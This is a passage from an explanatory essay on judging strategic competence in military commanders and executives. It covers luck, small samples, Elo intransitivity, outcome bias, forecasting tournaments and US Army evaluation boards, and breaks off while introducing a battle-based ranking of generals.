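# How militaries and organizations assess human strategic competence

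## What strategic competence means and how a test of it is judged

Strategic competence is the ability to choose and pursue aims against opponents who adapt, with limited resources and incomplete information. Armed forces look for it in the officers they promote to high command, and companies look for it in a chief executive. Both usually have to select someone before they can observe this ability. A peacetime army picks commanders for a war that may come in ten years or never, and few of the candidates have held high command in wartime. A company's board picks a chief executive to handle future market conditions and rivals that may not yet exist.

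The choice can go wrong on a large scale. When the United States entered the Second World War, it removed many of its peacetime commanders from ships and other senior posts. StrategyPage's *Why Do Stupid Generals Survive?* (2011), an article on a military commentary website, attributes this to an evaluation system that had picked officers well suited to peacetime command. This is a commentator's interpretation, and officers fail in war for many reasons. But the worry is fair, because a selection system can produce good peacetime commanders for years without anyone learning how they would perform in a war.

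### What the term covers

Two American defense analysts, Krepinevich and Watts (2009), make the fullest attempt to define the ability in *Regaining Strategic Competence*. They describe strategy as finding or creating asymmetric advantages, strengths the other side cannot easily match, and using them to reach one's ultimate objectives. The strategist must do this with scarce resources, against opponents, and without being able to predict the outcome. The definition applies to chess and business as well as war.

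Much of what is called strategy is not strategy in this sense. Krepinevich and Watts complain that the US national security strategy of 2002 was mostly a list of desirable goals, such as strengthening alliances and defusing regional conflicts, with little on how to achieve them against opposition. They also separate strategy from planning, which coordinates resources in time and space after someone has had the strategic idea. Richard Rumelt, a business professor on whom they rely heavily, dismisses most corporate strategic plans as rolling budgets with a market-share projection attached. A candidate who writes a good statement of aims or a well-organized schedule has not yet shown strategic competence, so a test needs to include scarce resources and an opponent who resists.

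Tactical skill is the skill most easily mistaken for strategic competence, because both are exercised against an opponent. Krepinevich and Watts cite the US Navy's TOPGUN fighter school, and the realistic training that followed it, as proof that most service members can learn to make sound tactical decisions under time pressure. They think strategic insight is a different skill, that few people have it, and that most people have either developed it by their early twenties or never will. The evidence for the last claim is thin. It includes one experienced observer's impression of National War College students and laboratory research on how people solve problems by sudden insight, but neither shows that the ability is fixed for life. History gives much better support to the more modest claim that tactical proficiency does not guarantee strategic competence.

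Leadership is the ability to get people to act together under strain, regardless of who chose the aim. A commander can inspire an army to pursue the wrong aim. Intelligence, meaning general reasoning ability, presumably helps a strategist, but Krepinevich and Watts argue that none of intelligence, education or experience is enough.

Success is harder to separate from strategic competence because the purpose of strategy is to win, but the outcome doesn't always reflect the quality of the choices. Rumelt treats a strategy as an educated guess, and Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, compared war to a game of cards. Krepinevich and Watts take the Second World War as their main case. They cite the military historian Trevor Dupuy, who estimated that German ground forces were 20 to 30 percent more effective in combat than the British and Americans in 1943 and 1944.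 Krepinevich and Watts partly blame Germany's defeat on Hitler's strategic blunders, including his invasion of the Soviet Union without understanding what resources its defeat might take. But they concede that the Allies won for many reasons, and that such a historical case can generally show a correlation between strategy and outcome without proving the cause.

### The three levels of war

Military writers sort decisions in war into levels. In *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022), the U.S. Army's main manual on how it fights, the tactical level covers battles and smaller engagements. The operational level covers campaigns, which link a series of battles to a larger objective. At the strategic level, leaders set the aims of the war and decide how to use all of a country's means, diplomatic and economic as well as military, to reach them. The manual splits the strategic level into one part for the nation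 and one for a theater, a large region under a single commander, but the distinction matters little here. These definitions come from the 2022 edition, and the Army issued a newer one in March 2025 (Maxwell, 2025, *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*).

Hannibal, the Carthaginian general who invaded Italy in 218 BCE, is the standard example of a commander who wins battles but loses the war. The historian Devereaux (2025) retells his story in terms of the levels of war in *The Importance of the Battle of Cannae*.

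Hannibal was superb at the tactical level. At Cannae, in 216 BCE, he had about 50,000 men against some 86,000 Romans. He pushed his lighter infantry forward in the center. As he expected, the Romans drove it back and advanced into a pocket between the heavier African troops on either side. The Africans turned inward. Hannibal's cavalry, which had already beaten the Roman cavalry, then struck the Roman infantry from behind. According to the Roman historian Livy, 47,700 Romans died and another 19,300 became prisoners.

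The campaign around the battle made sense too. A little over half of Rome's soldiers came from subordinate allied communities in Italy, and Hannibal wanted to break up that alliance. He marched overland from Spain because Rome controlled the sea. In Italy he ravaged the allies' land to make them defect and to draw out Roman armies and destroy them. He destroyed several, and after Cannae part of southern Italy revolted.

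Strategically it was not enough. Many allies stayed loyal, some of them because a hostile neighbor had gone over to Hannibal. Rome raised new armies, avoided giving Hannibal the battles he wanted and attacked where he was absent. It finished off Carthaginian rule in Spain, on whose manpower he depended, in 206, and invaded North Africa in 204. Carthage called Hannibal home, and in 202 he lost the battle of Zama and with it the war. (So he did not win literally every battle, though the one he lost came when the war was nearly over.)

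It is still debatable how much of Hannibal's failure was due to poor strategy. Livy reports that one of Hannibal's own officers rebuked him after Cannae for not knowing how to use a victory. Devereaux thinks he had few options, since Rome had walls, two legions inside them and huge reserves elsewhere. In this view, Hannibal correctly identified Rome's dependence on its allies but was even more exposed himself in Spain, and the gap in resources was too wide for any general to close. That verdict is slightly at odds with Devereaux's own figures, which give Carthage a peak of 165,000 men in 215, when Rome had 110,000 in the field, though Rome reached 185,000 by 212.

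Americans met the same problem in Vietnam. *On Strategy* (Summers, 1982) opens with an exchange in Hanoi in April 1975. Harry Summers, a US Army colonel, told a North Vietnamese colonel that the North had never beaten the Americans on the battlefield. The North Vietnamese colonel replied that this might be so, but it was "also irrelevant". Summers concluded that civilian analysts had worked out why to fight and with what means, but the military had failed to work out how to use those means to reach the political end. *The Enduring Lessons of Vietnam* (Clemis, 2025) also traces the defeat to a preference for battlefield victory over other forms of national power.

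The levels are a convention, and the boundaries between them are imprecise. The operational level entered US Army doctrine only in 1982, and *Levels of Failure* (LeFever, 2020) argues that the three-level model connects tactics to national policy poorly. Test designers need to know whether the same ability serves at each level, but the sources disagree. The US Army holds that the skills differ by level and that training and education improve them. Krepinevich and Watts doubt that training can produce strategic insight. They also think strategy and campaign design draw on much the same skills, so they praise a British staff course that, by their account, helps identify officers who can move from tactics to campaigns. If the Army is right, success on such a course is weaker evidence of strategic ability than they suppose.

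### Reliability, validity, criterion and range restriction

Four terms from the psychology of testing help in judging any method of selection.

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same person agree. If two boards read the same officers' files and rank the officers in very different orders, neither ranking is reliable.

Validity is how far a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Shepard (2016), following U.S. professional testing standards, ties validity to a particular use of a test rather than to the test itself. A simulated tank battle might be valid for choosing a battalion commander but useless for choosing the head of a theater command.

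The criterion is the later result that a test should predict. For a test of salespeople, it might be next year's sales. For a test of generals, the natural criterion is performance in war, but war may never come, so researchers use substitutes such as promotion or a superior's rating. The choice of substitute matters because the same test can predict one criterion well and another badly. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), teaching material from the professional society for psychologists who study work, warns that a selection tool may improve results in one part of an organization while doing harm in another.

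Psychologists often report validity as a correlation between the score and the criterion, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations for real selection methods are modest. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives averages of 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.31 for tests of general mental ability and 0.29 for assessment centers. It also lists newer estimates of 0.23 for mental ability and 0.33 for assessment centers. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9 percent of the differences in performance between people, which is useful to an employer who hires hundreds but leaves a great deal of doubt about any one candidate. All these figures use overall job performance as the criterion, and most jobs involve no adaptive opponent.

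Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when researchers can study only people who have already passed a selection process. Suppose an army gives brigade commands only to colonels with outstanding evaluations. The commanders' evaluations will be nearly identical, so they will hardly predict which commanders do well, even if evaluations would predict performance well among colonels in general.

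Researchers can correct for this, but they can also overcorrect. According to Sackett and colleagues, about 80 percent of the studies behind the older estimates tested current employees, among whom restriction is usually small, yet earlier analysts applied the large correction that suits studies of job applicants. This was a main reason the estimate for mental ability tests fell from 0.51 in the standard 1998 summary to 0.31 in the revision. Some psychologists dispute the change. Restriction is a worse problem for studies of senior commanders, because those who are passed over never command at that level and so produce no results to compare.

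### The four instruments

Organizations rely mainly on four instruments to find people with this ability.

The oldest method is the file review, in which senior officers score a candidate's written evaluations and assignment history. The US Army has chosen its battalion commanders through centralized selection since 1975. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, calls those commanders the "seed corn" for the Army's future strategic leaders, meaning that the Army draws most of its future generals from people it first selected for a tactical job.

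An opposing force is a unit whose standing job is to play the enemy against units that come to train, giving them a practiced opponent that wants to win. The best-known American example is at the National Training Center in California. According to StrategyPage's *Tarnished Brass* (2007), official policy barred the use of results there in promotion decisions, but word of a bad showing got around and could hurt a career. If so, the Army had a demanding test of command but did not officially use it to judge commanders.

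In a free-play exercise, both sides choose their own actions and nobody fixes the outcome in advance. Rules and umpires decide what happens when the sides clash. This process, called adjudication, strongly influences who appears to have done well.

An assessment center is a procedure, despite the name. According to the international guidelines that Indiana University Northwest quotes, several trained assessors watch candidates work through simulated tasks and then pool their judgments in a meeting or by a statistical formula. The result is often a single score called the overall assessment rating.

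| Instrument | What it observes | Who the opponent is | Who scores | Later result that serves as a check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record | Past evaluations and assignments | Whoever the candidate happened to face, often nobody | Superiors, then a selection board | Promotion, or ratings in the next command |
| Opposing force | A commander and unit in simulated battle | A standing unit that plays the enemy | Observers and trainers at the center | Seldom any for the individual commander |
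| Free play | Decisions in an exercise with an open outcome | Another team that is trying to win | Umpires, who mainly judge the clash | Seldom any; at best, later exercises or war |
| Assessment center | Behavior in several simulated tasks | Often nobody, sometimes role players or other candidates | Several trained assessors | Overall job performance, usually as supervisors rate it |

The two instruments with the most demanding opponents have the weakest checks in the last column, while the assessment center, which has the most research behind it, often has no real opponent. Most of the evidence concerns either tactical command, at the level of battalions and brigades, or general management, so each result has to be treated as evidence about the level it measured. Outfighting a good opposing force gives the army a reason to trust a commander with a brigade, but before trusting the same person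 with a war, the army would also need to know how far skill at one level carries over to the next.

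## Why strategic ability is hard to measure

According to a much-repeated story, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, how many generals were "great". Groves said about three in a hundred, and defined a great general as one who had won five major battles in a row. Fermi calculated that if the two sides are usually about equal, an average general has a 1 in 2 chance of winning a battle and a 1 in 32 chance of winning five in a row, which is also about three in a hundred. The calculation is correct even if the conversation never took place. Hunter's *Is the Result Due to Mathematical Probability or Individual Merit?* quotes the story from the statistician W. Edwards Deming, who credits the military historian John Keegan.

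Fermi's calculation shows that Groves would have counted about as many great generals even if all generals were equally able, so he could not use his test to determine whether they differed in talent. Luck is only one obstacle to measuring strategic ability, and a longer record would not remove all the others.

### Luck

A winning streak carries some information about a commander's ability. Suppose that 100 of an army's 1,000 commanders are strong and win 70 percent of their battles, while the other 900 are average and win 50 percent. About 17 of the strong commanders (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168) and 28 of the average ones will win all of their first five battles. If the army picks everyone with a perfect record, it gets 45 commanders, of whom 17, or about 37 percent, are strong. That is much better than the 10 percent it would get by picking at random, but most of its choices are average, and it has passed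 over 83 of the 100 strong commanders. A commander would need seven straight wins to be more likely strong than average, and fourteen for the army to be 90 percent sure.

In *Theory of aces*, the electrical engineers Simkin and Roychowdhury looked for skill among German fighter pilots of the First World War, who fought far more often than generals do. The records list 2,894 pilots, with 6,759 credited victories and 810 defeats in which the pilot was killed or captured. On average, pilots lost about 10.7 percent of the engagements that had a recorded result. If every pilot had this rate, any one of them would have about a 1 in 8,500 chance of winning 80 in a row, the score of the top ace, Manfred von Richthofen. The chance that at least one of the 2,894 would do it is 29 percent.

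The pilots probably differed in skill. About 25 percent lost their first recorded fight, but only 7 percent of those who reached a fifth fight lost it. Either the weaker pilots died early or the survivors improved, and the data don't show which. Assuming that nobody improved, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimate that Richthofen was most likely in the top 27 percent for skill, and conclude that the highest scores were due mainly to luck. They defend the assumption by pointing out that learning would make the differences in innate talent even smaller. That is true, but an air force choosing a squadron leader cares about a pilot's current skill, whether innate or learned.

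### Few trials

With enough trials, luck averages out. The number needed is larger than most people would guess.

Suppose an army wants to tell a commander who wins 60 percent of battles from one who wins 50 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of mistaking an average commander for a better one, and wants an 80 percent chance of spotting the better one. The usual approximation for the number of battles is

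n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 153

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance. So it takes about 150 battles, all of them independent and evenly matched. A commander who wins 70 percent is easier to spot and needs only about 37. Comparing two commanders with each other, when the army knows neither one's true rate, takes about 300 battles each if one wins 60 percent and the other 50.

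Few tests of strategy end in a simple win or loss, so psychologists would more often ask about reliability. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k trials when a single trial has reliability r:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability rises with the number of trials because ability affects every trial in the same way, while good and bad luck partly cancel out. If one trial has a reliability of 0.1, five trials together have a reliability of 0.36 and ten have 0.53. It takes 36 trials to reach 0.8, a common standard for a good test.

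The formula assumes that every trial tests the same ability and that luck in one trial is unrelated to luck in the next. Real campaigns violate both assumptions. The battles of one campaign share an army, a supply line and an enemy, so ten of them provide less information than ten independent trials would.

### Unequal resources

Fermi assumed the two sides were about equal in strength. When they aren't, a good record may reflect the army's strength more than the commander's skill. An average commander whose superior army wins 70 percent of its battles has the same record as a skilled commander who wins 70 percent with an army no better than the enemy's. More battles won't distinguish the two commanders, because both records will settle at 70 percent.

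The German pilots had about eight credited victories for every recorded defeat. Simkin and Roychowdhury suggest several reasons for this besides skill. The Germans fought mostly behind their own lines, so a German pilot who was forced down could fly again, while an Allied pilot forced down there became a prisoner. The aces also flew fighters, often against less well-armed aircraft.

Correcting results for differences in numbers and equipment can hide strategic skill, because gaining an advantage in numbers or position is a large part of a strategist's job. A general might spend a month maneuvering so as to attack 10,000 men with 30,000. If an analyst gives credit only for results beyond what three-to-one odds would predict, the general gets none for the maneuver. Similarly, a chief executive whose company sells into a booming market may have foreseen the boom or may have been in that market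 by chance.

### Dependence on the opponent

A chess player's Elo rating is a single number, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the predicted chance that one beats the other. A similar rating for strategists would be convenient, but such ratings work only if skill is transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C.

Giving each player a single rating, with the higher-rated player expected to win, fails in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose A always plays rock, B scissors and C paper. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so A's rating would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. The problem remains if the advantages are only partial. Suppose each player beats the next 70 percent of the time. If they all play each other equally often, everyone wins half their games and gets the same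 rating. The ratings then predict an even contest in every match, and each prediction is off by 20 percentage points.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) shows that Elo ratings can reproduce players' true chances of winning if and only if the odds multiply for every three players. For example, if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. This condition can fail even without a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent, and A beats C 90 percent. Ratings that fit the first two figures would predict that A beats C only 57 percent of the time.

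A single rating also depends on who is in the pool. In the 70 percent example, suppose A faces ten opponents, eight who play like B and two who play like C. A wins 62 percent of the time and looks strong. With the same play, A would win only 38 percent of the time against two like B and eight like C, and would look weak.

It is not clear how much it matters in practice that players can form cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. People have found cycles in human chess and in complex strategy video games such as StarCraft II. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) warns that detailed win probabilities can contain cycles even when nothing about the game suggests them. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), however, argues that real-world games are transitive and that Elo fails on them because their odds do not multiply as it requires. If so,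 it may be possible to rank players but not to predict the result of a given match from their ratings.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposes adding numbers to each player's rating that capture who does well against whom. But each extra number takes more games to estimate, and commanders fight few battles. An opponent in war can also change how they fight partway through, as the Romans did after Cannae, when they stopped giving Hannibal the kind of battle he won.

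### What another leader would have done

A selector wants to know how much better things went under this leader than they would have gone under someone else, but can only observe what happened under the leader who was in charge.

Historians still debate whether Hannibal wasted his victory at Cannae in 216 BCE, because nobody can rerun the campaign with a different general and see whether Rome falls. They can compare similar cases, but no two wars are similar enough for the comparison to settle much.

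Strategic ability would be easier to measure if strategy had large and obvious effects. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Betts responds to skeptics who think war is too complex and uncertain for strategy to work. He answers ten of their critiques but still concludes that the prospects of successfully implementing any particular strategy are weak at best. If he is right, even a good strategy will often fail, and we can infer little from a single failure about the person who chose it.

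A test can let assessors compare many candidates by giving them all the same problem, but the problem then has to be artificial or small.

### Long delays

Hannibal's final defeat, at Zama, came fourteen years after his victory at Cannae. Anyone who assessed him in 215 BCE by the armies he had destroyed and the allies he had won over would have wrongly predicted that he would win the war, even though those were the right measures given his aims.

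Delay also makes it hard to collect enough trials. If a leader completes one major strategic undertaking every two years, the 36 trials in the Spearman-Brown example would take 72 years. During the delay, successors take over, alter the plan and share the credit or blame.

### No agreed criterion

Even if people knew every result, they would still disagree about what counts as success. Groves counted battles, which places Hannibal among the best generals in history even though he lost his war against Rome.

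Something as simple as shooting down an aircraft raised the same problem. In the First World War, the British credited their pilots with "moral" victories, such as forcing an enemy to land behind his own lines, and gave a full victory to each of several pilots who shared in one. The official German rules allowed neither. Five victories made a pilot an ace, so some British aces would not have qualified under German rules. (The Germans bent their rules too, and sometimes credited three victories when the enemy had lost only one or two aircraft.)

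When results don't show how good someone is, organizations ask that person's colleagues. Psychologists who study skilled professionals at work mostly do the same, as Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein explain in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). A fire captain counts as an expert if other firefighters say that a fire would not have spread as far with that captain in charge. This method is reasonable when there is nothing better, but colleagues have to guess what another leader would have achieved, and they usually already know how the fire turned out.

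### Outcome bias

Knowing the result distorts how people judge a decision. In a classic study, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave people decisions to judge, along with everything the decision-maker had known, and varied only the outcome. In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8 percent of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), people rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

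| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Effect of a good outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.70 points higher |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0 points higher, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Choices between money gambles, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 points higher |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30, and the physician's future competence, from 0 to 100 | 2.9 points higher for the decision, 3.4 for competence |
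| 5 | 111 | Whether to let a fellow student choose gambles for them | After wins, 18 became more willing and 1 less; after losses, 5 more and 20 less |

The later experiments ruled out legitimate reasons for rating a decision by its outcome. Participants might have suspected that a physician knew something they did not, so Experiment 3 used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man who turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300 received an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. In Experiment 4, the physician made the decision but other staff operated, so a death could not reflect badly on the physician's surgical skill.

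Experiment 5 is closest to the problem of choosing a commander, because participants had to decide whether to put another student in charge of their own winnings. That student drew once from an ordinary deck of cards and once from a "mystery" deck with an unknown mix of red and black, where red paid $20. In one version the student started with the mystery deck and then switched. Switching made more sense after a loss than after a win, because a black card suggested that the mystery deck was a poor one. So the losing student had chosen better than the winning one, but participants still grew more willing to trust the winner and less willing to trust the loser.

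People let outcomes affect how they judge decisions even when they think outcomes shouldn't count. In Experiment 1, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but all seven still showed the bias. However, in nearly half of the pairs of cases in that experiment, participants gave the same rating whether the outcome was good or bad.

Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found the same effect when they repeated part of Experiment 1 online with 692 people. Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. One likely reason the difference grew is that each person saw only one version of the case. In 1988 everyone saw both, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated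 it.

Lipshitz and Barak (1995), in *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*, had officers of the Israel Defense Forces evaluate military decisions that ended in success or failure. The outcome affected how good the officers thought the decision process had been, and failure had a stronger effect than success. If promotion boards judge decisions the same way, officers have a reason to avoid risks that are worth taking.

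It is sometimes reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision when the person judging it knows little about what the decision-maker knew. Most boards that review a general's record are in that position, so they are right to give some weight to results. But they will probably give too much, particularly when they have not read the available details of the decision.

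### Judging the decision instead of the result

Decision analysts usually respond to these problems by arguing that a decision is a bet, and should be graded on the stakes and odds at the time rather than on its outcome. A poker player who bets all their chips with an 80 percent chance of winning has played well even if they lose. By the same reasoning, an organization could record what a commander knew, hide what happened next, and ask experienced officers to grade the choice. This would keep luck and outcome bias out of the grade.

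Grading a decision by its odds of success when it was made works well for cards, because anyone can calculate the odds. In war nobody knows them, and much of what separates good strategists from bad ones is how well they estimate them. Graders have to rely on their own sense of the situation, so the accuracy of their grades depends on their own strategic judgment.

Kahneman and Klein studied when expert intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong and Klein had spent much of his studying firefighters and others whose intuition was very good. But they agreed on two conditions. Observable cues must have a stable relationship to what happens next, and people must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can spot an infection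 before a blood test detects it because sick infants show signs and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. Experts' confidence is not a reliable guide to whether their intuition is right.

Kahneman and Klein's "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009) argues that skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues and a chance to learn them through practice and feedback. It lists warfare, alongside poker, as an environment with valid cues despite its uncertainty, because the best moves reliably improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it. It also says that long-term political forecasts have practically no validity. The paper doesn't specify a level of war, and strategy seems to fall between these two categories. A battalion commander who fights many mock battles and hears each time what went wrong meets both conditions fairly well. Someone deciding whether to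 invade a country is partly making a long-term political forecast. Even if valid cues exist, hardly anyone makes that decision often enough, or hears the result soon enough, to learn them. So strategy clearly fails the condition on practice and feedback, and may also fail the one on valid cues.

People can be skilled at some parts of their job but not others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. A general with thirty years of sound tactical judgment may feel just as confident about strategy, with much less basis for that confidence.

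The same conditions apply to the people who select officers. In the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and an interview. He felt strongly that he knew how each candidate would do in training and eventually in combat. Reports from the officer school showed that the predictions had almost no validity, yet he still felt certain about each new candidate. People who select senior commanders are in a worse position because they rarely get such reports.

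A simple formula often beats an expert when cues are weak, largely because it treats every case the same way. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas did better in 63, experts in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. But building such a formula requires many similar cases and a measurable criterion, which strategy lacks.

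### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is the field where researchers have come closest to properly measuring judgment about world affairs. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, later ran a forecasting tournament with much shorter time horizons, and a team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won it.

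*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 743 of the team's forecasters over two years and 199 questions. One question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012. Forecasters gave probabilities, which they could update until the question closed. The researchers graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. If someone gives a 75 percent chance to an event that then occurs, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The forecasters averaged 0.30, while giving equal probability to every answer would have scored 0.53.

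This design avoids several of the obstacles. Because many people answered the same question, researchers could compare each forecaster with others in the same position and account for the question's difficulty. The criterion was clear, and the answers came in after an average of 109 days. Most importantly, there were many trials. The scores had a very good reliability of 0.88, but the Spearman-Brown formula implies a reliability of only about 0.04 to 0.06 for a single question. Five questions, the same as the number of battles Groves wanted, would give roughly 0.2, which is too low to show much about differences in skill.

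The differences between forecasters also lasted. After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, and the two groups stayed a little more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the tournament. The researchers also put the top 2 percent into elite groups of "superforecasters", who stayed highly accurate for two years, although one would expect their accuracy to drop somewhat as luck evened out, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. Individual talent doesn't fully explain that result, since working in a good team also helps. Even among ordinary forecasters, those in teams did better, and some of them kept that advantage for both years.

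So judgment about messy political events can be measured, given a hundred or more questions. But forecasting is only part of strategy, and the tournament left out much of the rest. IARPA wrote the questions, whereas a strategist has to work out which questions matter. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organizers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10 and 90 percent, and most concerned events less than a year away. These limits excluded many of the unlikely disasters and slow changes that decide wars. Forecasters could also skip questions they didn't like.

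As a test of strategy, the tournament mainly lacked an opponent. North Korea did not adjust its nuclear program to defeat the forecasters, who had no forces to commit and risked only their place on the leaderboard. The tournament came closest to testing strategy with its conditional questions, such as whether North Korea would test again if the United Nations extended its sanctions list, and whether it would if the list stayed the same. Strategists need this kind of comparison, but the United Nations could do only one of the two, so only one of each forecaster's two predictions could be scored.

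## Judging commanders and executives by their records

Most organizations choose leaders by looking at what the candidates have already done. This takes little extra effort, because the record already exists, and it covers years of real work. An army's selection board mostly reads superiors' written evaluations of each officer. Researchers who study generals, coaches and chief executives more often start from results, such as battles won or profits earned, and try to work out how much of them was due to the leader.

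### How the US Army turns a file into a ranking

The US Army's selection of battalion commanders is the best-documented example. A battalion commander is a lieutenant colonel, typically with 17 to 20 years of service, who leads about 500 soldiers. Close to 90 percent of the Army's generals have held the job, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Senior commanders used to pick their own battalion commanders, a system described in the article as nepotistic, and the Army moved the decision to central boards to make it fairer. For several years the Army also gave candidates tests and interviews, but in 2025 it went back to relying on their personnel files, according to the Task & Purpose article *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders*.

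An officer's file grows by one evaluation a year, or more if the officer changes jobs. *Military Officer Performance* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the procedure. The officer's supervisor, known as the rater, comments on the officer's performance and ticks one of four boxes, from "excels" to "unsatisfactory". The rater's own supervisor, the senior rater, then judges the officer's potential, also with a box and a comment. The senior rater may not know the officer well, because the U.S. Army's evaluation regulation, *AR 623-3* (2025), normally requires senior raters to have served in that role for only 60 days.

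Several senior officers on a board score each eligible officer's file. *Reinventing the Leader Selection Process* (Spain, 2020) reports that under the system the Army used until 2019, about 1,900 officers were eligible each year for some 450 commands, and a file review took about 90 seconds. *Battalion Commanders Are the Seed Corn of the Army* (McConville and McGee, 2019), by two generals who led the later reform, puts the average at two minutes. The Army divides the files by type of work, such as operations or logistics. The scores produce an order of merit list that ranks the officers, according to Task & Purpose. Officers near the top get commands, and the higher they are on the list, the more their preferences count in deciding which one.

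The board has little text to judge from. A former officer told Task & Purpose that the most important comments average 110 characters, or 18 words, per evaluation, and that boards generally look at five evaluations. This is one person's count, but Spain also describes the key text as shorter than a typical tweet. Five such comments total 90 words, or about half a minute of reading, so giving board members more time would not help much unless the files also contained more information.

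Because the comments are so short, small differences in wording carry a lot of meaning. GAO interviewed 19 officers who had served on promotion boards across the services, and 16 of them knew of phrases that raters use as signals. "Promote immediately" and "future general" are good signs. Board members take vague praise, or the absence of such phrases, as a sign that the rater doesn't really support the officer. They had learned to read these signals over their careers, without any training. A good officer whose supervisor doesn't know these phrases could therefore look mediocre.

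### What the evaluations measure

Raters have a reason to be generous to people they work with, but a board cannot use ratings to compare officers if everyone gets the top one. The Army therefore lets each rater give the top rating to at most 50 percent of the officers they rate in a given grade, counted over the rater's career.

The cap limits inflation but makes a rating depend on who else the rater has supervised. Suppose one colonel supervises ten excellent majors and another supervises ten mediocre ones. If each gives the five top ratings allowed, five mediocre majors will be rated above five excellent ones. Raters also have to save top ratings for people they haven't met yet. One officer told GAO that raters may withhold high ratings from officers close to retirement, who have less use for them. For these reasons GAO doubted that the cap produces accurate distinctions and recommended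 that the Army study its effects.

Marine Corps raters score officers on 14 attributes from 1 to 7. The Corps calculates both the officer's average and the average the rater has given to everyone of that rank. A 4.5 from someone who usually gives 4.0 is a better sign than a 5.0 from someone who usually gives 5.5, but the averages can't show whether the second rater is lenient or has had better officers.

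GAO compared the evaluation systems of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force with 11 practices drawn from research and other organizations. All four services fully followed the same five practices. Three services had no policy of linking their expectations of individual officers to the organization's goals. Of the 31 officers GAO interviewed about their own evaluations, 15 had received no feedback with their latest report.

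The most serious gap for selection is that none of the four services regularly checks whether its rating system works. Army officials said their last full review ended in 2014, and the Marine Corps' last major study dated from 1996. Without regular checks, a service can't know how well its ratings identify good officers, let alone good strategists. The Defense Department generally agreed with GAO's 20 recommendations. In February 2026, Army officials told GAO that they were setting up a working group on the rating system, but that changing the evaluation regulation to require more feedback could take three to five years.

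All 19 board members who responded said they had enough information to decide, and 17 said they had enough time. GAO warns that such a small group of volunteers can't represent all board members. Their answers are also weak evidence that they choose well, since they never find out how the rejected officers would have done.

Company directors seem to have the same difficulty learning from experience. The University of Mississippi's *Experience Does Not Guarantee Success for Hiring CEOs* (2025) describes a *Strategic Management Journal* study that found that directors who had hired more chief executives did not tend to choose better-performing ones, and there was some evidence that their choices performed slightly worse.

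### Ranking generals by their battles

Judging leaders by results avoids relying on superiors' opinions. In 2017 the analyst Ethan Arsht used Wikipedia data on 3,580 battles to rank 6,619 generals. He borrowed the method from baseball, where "wins above replacement" estimates how many more games a team won with a given player than it would have with an ordinary substitute.

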